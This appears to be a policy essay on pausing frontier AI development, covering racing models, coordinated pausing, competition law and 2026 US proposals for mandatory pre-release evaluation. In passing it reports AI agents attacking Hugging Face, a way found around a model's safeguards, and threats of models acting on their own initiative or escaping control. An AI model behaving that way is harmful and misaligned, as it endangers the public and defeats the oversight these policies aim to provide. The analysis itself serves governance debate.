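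If each firm suspects that the other might never stop, detecting a rival's stop more quickly can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. The temptation fades when detection is very fast, because a firm that stops knows its rival will soon follow. When trust is low enough, both firms always race.

Rivals would notice a launch, but they would need technology that hardly exists to check what a company is doing inside its data centres. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, none of this technology is mature, and barely 50 people in the world are working on it, even by some optimistic counts.

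### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that would make developers wait together. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too. They also restrict access to those already on the market and hold back related research papers.
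4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, with help from outside experts.
5. Everyone resumes once the safeguards meet a set standard.

This is a conditional pause, but it goes further than most company policies because one developer's bad result stops the others as well. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends | Main weakness |
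|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Profit may outweigh public pressure |
| Agreement among developers | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
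| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may weaken them |

They think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that governments should eventually require pauses by law. They also warn that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and that one that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up. A standing pause gives developers less opportunity to do this, because each model waits on its own schedule.

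Competition law is a serious obstacle to voluntary versions of the pause. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Rivals who agree to delay their products could violate both, and US courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make their commitments separately, avoid discussing prices or output, and share test results through an auditor so that they never deal with each other directly.

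US law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and safety standards instead of condemning them automatically. A shared testing standard is therefore easier to defend than a shared launch date. If a law required the pause, companies would not need to agree with each other to do it.

### Would a pause hand the lead to someone else?

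Critics object that a careful developer who waits only lets a careless one get ahead. The leading US companies are close. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than a few months apart, and in November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a frontier model within the same ten days. Release dates are a rough guide to the gap, because companies choose when to launch, but these dates fit his estimate.

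Chinese developers are further behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates the gap at four to eight months. Fist and colleagues put both Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind. Both estimates date from August 2026, and the gap may have changed since.

A long pause can achieve less when a rival is close behind. Suppose that a model could help attackers and its developer needs six months to build good safeguards. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards after two months, attackers will use that one, and the last four months of waiting will do little to prevent misuse. If the nearest rival is eight months behind, all six months are useful. A six-week pause would end before the rival's release in both cases.

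The objection is weaker if the danger comes from the model itself. If a model might attack targets on its own initiative, holding it back removes that danger no matter what competitors release, though their models may be dangerous too.

The effect of a pause also depends on whether research stops. If a developer halted all research for six weeks for each of three models a year, it would lose about four months of work every year, enough to erase most leads over competitors. A pause before release delays each launch by six weeks but lets research continue, so the delays don't accumulate. The developer still loses sales, and perhaps some customers permanently.

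One reply to the objection is that progress by leaders also speeds up their followers. Chinese companies train models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation, and use methods that American researchers discovered. AI Futures Project estimates that if US development stopped completely, China would need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months. Chinese developers would then be advancing at a third to two-thirds of the current frontier pace, so a complete six-week halt would shorten the US lead by two to four weeks.

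Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that preventing distillation could add about seven months to the US lead. Nobody can distil a model without access to its answers, so delaying a release also delays followers who rely on distillation. The delay doesn't help if they steal the weights, and it helps less against US rivals that do their own frontier research. The AI Futures Project favours slowing down AI, and its figures are judgements about a halt that has never happened.

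### Changing the assumptions

The exact numbers in these models are sensitive to their assumptions. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, the benefit of a common rule falls from 69 percentage points to 21, though racing is still faster than the common rule would allow.

At all three levels of restraint in Gan's model, a company that restrains itself while others don't achieves only 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every company. Its rivals slow down or speed up in response, depending on how large the prize for winning is.

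The effect of extra companies is less certain. In the main version of Gan's model, the total danger stays the same when more companies join at the same pace. If each new company instead brings its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five companies.

In the one-developer calculation, Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and Gan's model, private firms move too fast whenever they bear only part of the harm. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care only about their own profits can slow down instead of racing, even without a law, if the risk to those profits is high enough and each firm can see what the other is doing.

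Waiting is valuable only if someone uses the time well. In the one-developer formula, a pause prevents no harm if nobody can find or fix a flaw during it. The result is worse in Gan's model if nobody learns anything from safety research, because delay only adds months of exposure to dangerous models already in use, and even a rule binding every company would not slow them down.

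## Proposals for a mandatory pause, and the arguments over them

The main 2026 proposals for mandatory checks would bind every large developer. In Gan's model, this does far more good than one company restraining itself. The proposals differ over who, if anyone, could block a release.

### A government agency that can refuse

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly made. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.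 Amodei based the proposal on aircraft certification, where the choice of testers has mattered: the FAA delegated most of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing and missed the plane's flaw.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposal, Anthropic suggests a law that would give the government power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines that are tied to worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The difference between blocking and deterring matters because a developer that faced only a fine could decide to pay it, whereas one that needed permission would have to wait. Anthropic also suggests that legislators could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it later, so the first version of the law might not include the power to block deployments.

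Amodei's November principles, as Lifland quotes them, go further and say the government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, they could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen that wait substantially.

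The 60-to-90-day wait would not delay release to customers. A developer whose model passed its tests in three weeks could sell it immediately, but its own researchers could not use it to build a successor until the wait ended. The wait would be a standing step because it would apply to every model in the defined class, but it would end automatically unless the agency intervened. Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

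Lifland's group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These median forecasts assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers less, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

In *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) makes a similar case. He wants an independent assessment of whether a model is safe to release, and a ban on releasing any model that fails. Decisions would be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. One candidate to do the vetting is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that already tests models when developers volunteer them.

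CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million. If five developers each submitted six models a year, the current budget would allow $500,000 per review, and a $100 million budget would allow about $3.3 million. EquiStamp's estimate of what unpublished software flaws cost suggests that a single new hacking test could use up all $3.3 million. Evaluators could spread that cost over several models, but only until the models had mastered the test.

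### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. FINRA is a private organisation that brokers must join and fund. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions.

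An AI regulator of this kind could pay its staff more than the government can. This would be an advantage because, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), CAISI's main constraint would be the cost of experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Such a regulator would also make decisions about particular models somewhat more independent of the White House.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker on independence. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can withstand angering any one of them. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, each of which might supply a fifth of an AI regulator's income. Even FINRA has missed serious fraud. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that it had received repeated warnings about the financier Allen Stanford and failed to investigate them properly.

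The power to stop a release might also need government backing. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An industry body for AI might face the same limit. If so, a government agency would have to quickly confirm each decision to block a release.

### A required evaluation without a veto

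OpenAI's plan of June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the government evaluator, before public release. The requirement would take effect once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without waiting for the evaluation. Khan's paper reproduces the plan with a critique of each provision.

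OpenAI argues that no single institution should be the gatekeeper. Khan accepts that this concern is legitimate but points out that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", so a developer could benefit from submitting a model when the evaluators are busiest. She suggests funding the agency in proportion to its workload, or giving it a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline.

Without a veto, the plan relies on publicity and liability. A developer that ignored a warning would have to say so publicly, and victims might later sue. Liability works reasonably well for harms a company can pay for, but it does little about a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, as in the Larch example. Khan also notes that liability cannot undo a catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing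 the Frontier Essay*.

### What has reached Congress

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory reviews. He used a procedure called unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Because one objection was enough to block the request, the result is little evidence of how a full vote would go. Warner has promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*).

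Warner had already introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA could not refuse the release or order any changes, so the bill would in effect create a standing pause, but release would not depend on what the NSA found. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

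The bill would cover models that show, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, according to the text from Senator Warner's office (2026). That definition would include a dangerous model that cost little to train, but someone would have to judge how dangerous a model was before knowing whether the 21 days applied.

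The other main texts differ over who could stop a model:

| Text | Check before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Senate, 2025 | Testing by the Department of Energy for models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers that refuse to take part may not deploy |
| FRONTIER Act, House, July 2026 | Licensed private auditors check developers' safety claims, with no verdict on each release | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
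| AI Kill Switch Act, House, July 2026 | None | The government could shut down or restrict a risky model |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | A duty of care for developers | The government could block unsafe models |

The Risk Evaluation Act sets fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Warner's July bill sets a minimum of $100,000 a day. Both bills allow higher fines, but neither minimum would be enough to make Larch's developer comply, because it would lose about $7 million in sales for each day it waited.

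The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give auditors 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton mainly criticizes the act for not requiring anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. Any pause would therefore depend on a report from an auditor whom the developer pays.

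*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Representative Trahan's office, excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind that underlies chatbots. A developer therefore could not use a careless rival's model release as an excuse, as it might be able to under Meta's policy.

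Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (The Framework Podcast, 2026). The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A kill switch complements a pause before release but cannot replace it, since officials would use it after noticing a problem. It also wouldn't work on copies of a model whose weights are already public. A separate bill by Republican senator John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, failed to get unanimous consent in mid-September (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

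The Senate negotiators' draft came closest to a government veto with support from both parties. It would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On the day of Cruz's objection, House Speaker Mike Johnson joined AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

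If Congress overrides state law, it could close off the option of writing a standing pause into a framework that California enforces. Khan warns that Congress might cancel state laws years before federal evaluators are ready to replace them. OpenAI wants a single national framework. Anthropic would accept one only if it were at least as strong as its own proposal, and Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

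A draft bill from Anthropic also leaked. It set its thresholds at $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the company promised a revision after a backlash. California's law defines catastrophic risk with almost the same figures. They make sense as a description of harms that a developer must rule out before release, but a government that had to wait for that much harm before acting would act too late. The attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, would probably not have met the thresholds.

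### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, complains that mandatory approval would create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. His complaint has force because a frontier model would be obsolete after a three-year review, while a nuclear reactor would still be useful.

Defenders of a gate reply that it would cover very few companies. Anthropic's thresholds exempt any developer with less than $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending. Five developers would not have to wait in a queue like the DMV's if Congress paid for enough evaluators. At CAISI's present budget, Sacks would probably be right that such a queue would form.

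Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He says he held back from proposing binding rules in 2023 and 2024 partly because they might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Khan finds that part of this problem remains, because evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. Without an accepted test, an agency with a veto would have to rely on judgement. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, but would rather the government made them than companies assessing their own products. That seems right for severe risks, where a company bears only part of the harm, but the government will wrongly block some releases.

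### Political misuse of a veto

An administration could use a veto to punish a company it disliked, or to demand that a model give answers it preferred. Threatening a veto might be enough to get its way, since a developer losing $7 million a day would be tempted to settle quietly.

In response, Amodei proposes limiting the power to the four listed dangers and guarding against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Sexton adds that the government already has a veto in practice. In June it used export controls to shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. It did not act against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. A law with written criteria would at least give the company grounds for appeal.

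Sexton's reply is partly right, but a new law would not remove the government's existing powers. An administration could use both unless Congress also limited export controls. Private auditors would help only if they made the decision, but the FRONTIER Act gives that decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. The Larch rule, with a separate safety agency and published reasons for any override, would make interference easier to see but would not prevent it.

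American law raises another difficulty, because courts distrust any requirement to get official permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film board could review films in advance only if it decided quickly, went to court itself to ban a film, and carried the burden of proof. The invented rule for Larch sets no maximum time and puts the burden on the developer, so it would fail that test if releasing a model counted as speech.

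It is unsettled whether releasing an AI model is protected speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel treated encryption code as speech and ruled against the licensing of its export, though the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing. Publishing a model's weights seems closer to publishing code than selling access to an agent that books flights and writes software does. A mandatory pause might therefore be harder to defend for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released, than for paid services.

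### Entrenching the largest companies

Critics also point out that the companies proposing the rules, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could all afford them. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $65 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it, while one just above Anthropic's $500 million threshold would spend 4%.

The thresholds protect small companies until they grow. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up tries to enter the frontier tier, and says their effect on competition depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Public funding for the evaluations would remove much of the cost, but companies would still have to wait, which is harder on a company with one product than on one with ten.

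A mandatory pause would be harder on developers of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. These developers could pass a strict review only by showing that the model itself lacked the dangerous ability. In the summer, almost every major technology company signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Nvidia and Microsoft led it, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. A strict rule would favour companies that sell access over those that publish weights. Its supporters should acknowledge this disadvantage, though it results from a real difference in risk.

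### Lost benefits

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If frontier models speed up medicine, a mandatory pause before each release will delay some treatments, and the patients who die waiting for them will be left out of safety reports.

The loss is real but limited, because the delays don't accumulate from one model to the next. Where the main danger is misuse, Sexton's tiered access would reduce the loss further, since hospitals or power companies could use a model while the general public waited. Regulators could also weigh the benefits model by model, though this would give every developer a reason to exaggerate what its model could do.

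### Defences in society

Some opponents of a mandatory pause would rather put the effort into defenses such as better vaccines and more secure software. They argue that a pause only postpones the danger, because rivals and open-weight developers will have models with the same abilities within months, while these defenses protect against every model, including stolen and foreign ones. For misuse, this may be the best objection. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA has some protection even against someone who designs a pathogen with a model no regulator has seen.

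Anthropic and OpenAI both propose such defences alongside their rules for models. Anthropic's list includes DNA screening, early detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment, and replacement of old software in critical infrastructure. All of these take time. A pause can provide some of that time, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview did for companies with software to repair, but two months would not be enough to replace an electricity grid's software.

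The objection is weaker for loss of control. Anthropic admits that its plans for defending society against that danger are less developed, and it describes ways of detecting and shutting down rogue systems as research directions. Until better defences exist, checking the model is one of the few options.

### Before release or before internal use

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and others think that release is no longer the main barrier between a model and serious harm, so checks should happen before internal use or during training. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI had not yet released supports their view.

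The idea has gained political support. On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to require independent evaluations. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Amodei's November principles would also cover internal use.

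An internal gate would be harder to run. Developers produce many versions of a model during training, and staff have to use a model to test it. To address this, Amodei's waiting period would restrict only work that makes future models more capable, so safety researchers could start immediately. But an agent that repairs a data-processing program may be helping both safety and capabilities research, and an inspector would need detailed logs to tell which rule applied.

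Lifland doubts that judging each model's safety is currently the best way to slow AI down. His group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could enforce a cap without deciding whether any model was dangerous. But the cap would not catch a flaw in a model a company was about to sell.

A pause before release would still be useful. Before release, a developer can vet and monitor the people who use a model, but afterwards anyone with a credit card may be able to try it, including someone looking for help with a pathogen. The pause would also come before the publication of weights, the one step that nobody can undo.

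A mandatory pause before release could also influence what developers do earlier. The FDA can disregard evidence from a drug trial that broke its rules, which gives companies a reason to follow those rules long before they apply for approval. An AI agency could likewise refuse to consider a model unless the developer supplied complete records of its internal use from the first day. This would work as long as the developer needed customers, but a company that expected to gain more from using a model to build its successor than from selling it could choose never to apply.

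The two kinds of wait can overlap. Larch's 60-day wait begins with its first internal use, so a ban on using it for capability research could run during the same 60 days. Evaluators would examine one model for both purposes, and the ban would not delay its release.

### Surveys of experts and the public

In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a list of 50 safety practices to 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% agreed that the companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside auditors. This agreement was notable because no frontier developer had yet published the kind of safety policy that came later. But the experts were a small, selected group, and it is much easier to agree that companies should take these steps than to agree that a regulator should stop those that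 don't.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with US competitiveness, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. When asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred developing AI quickly even with fewer rules. The survey also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

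The Gallup question is useful because it included a drawback, but it left out how long the delay would be and who could impose it. Someone who wants stronger privacy rules and someone who wants a federal veto over new models could have chosen the same answer. The poll also predates the incidents of 2026.

An October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, found that most US adults think AI is developing too fast. This is consistent with support for a pause, but people may object to the speed of AI because they fear for their jobs, which a 60-day safety check would not protect.

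Poll results on California's Senate Bill 1047 varied with how the question was worded. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Polls for an organisation that favoured regulation found majorities in support. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it less favourably and found more people against it than for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

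Public support makes it safer for politicians to vote for a pause, and it may have encouraged members of both parties to introduce bills after the summer's incidents. It does not reliably predict whether those bills will pass, because few voters choose a senator based on AI policy, while AI companies care about the details of each bill. It is even weaker evidence of whether voters would keep supporting a pause that delayed a product they wanted, or one similar to a product a foreign rival had already released.

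AI company employees know more about unreleased models than the public does. In an open letter in the summer of 2026, some of them asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as AI Futures Project quotes it. The signers were not a random sample of staff, so the letter cannot show what most employees think.

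It also asked for something different from a pause before release. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a reader who interprets a pause as stepping on the brakes and pacing as not bolting a rocket engine to the car. Another commenter he quotes liked the idea but did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit. The tools the employees requested could help with that, and an inspector enforcing a 60 to 90 day wait on internal use would need some of them too.
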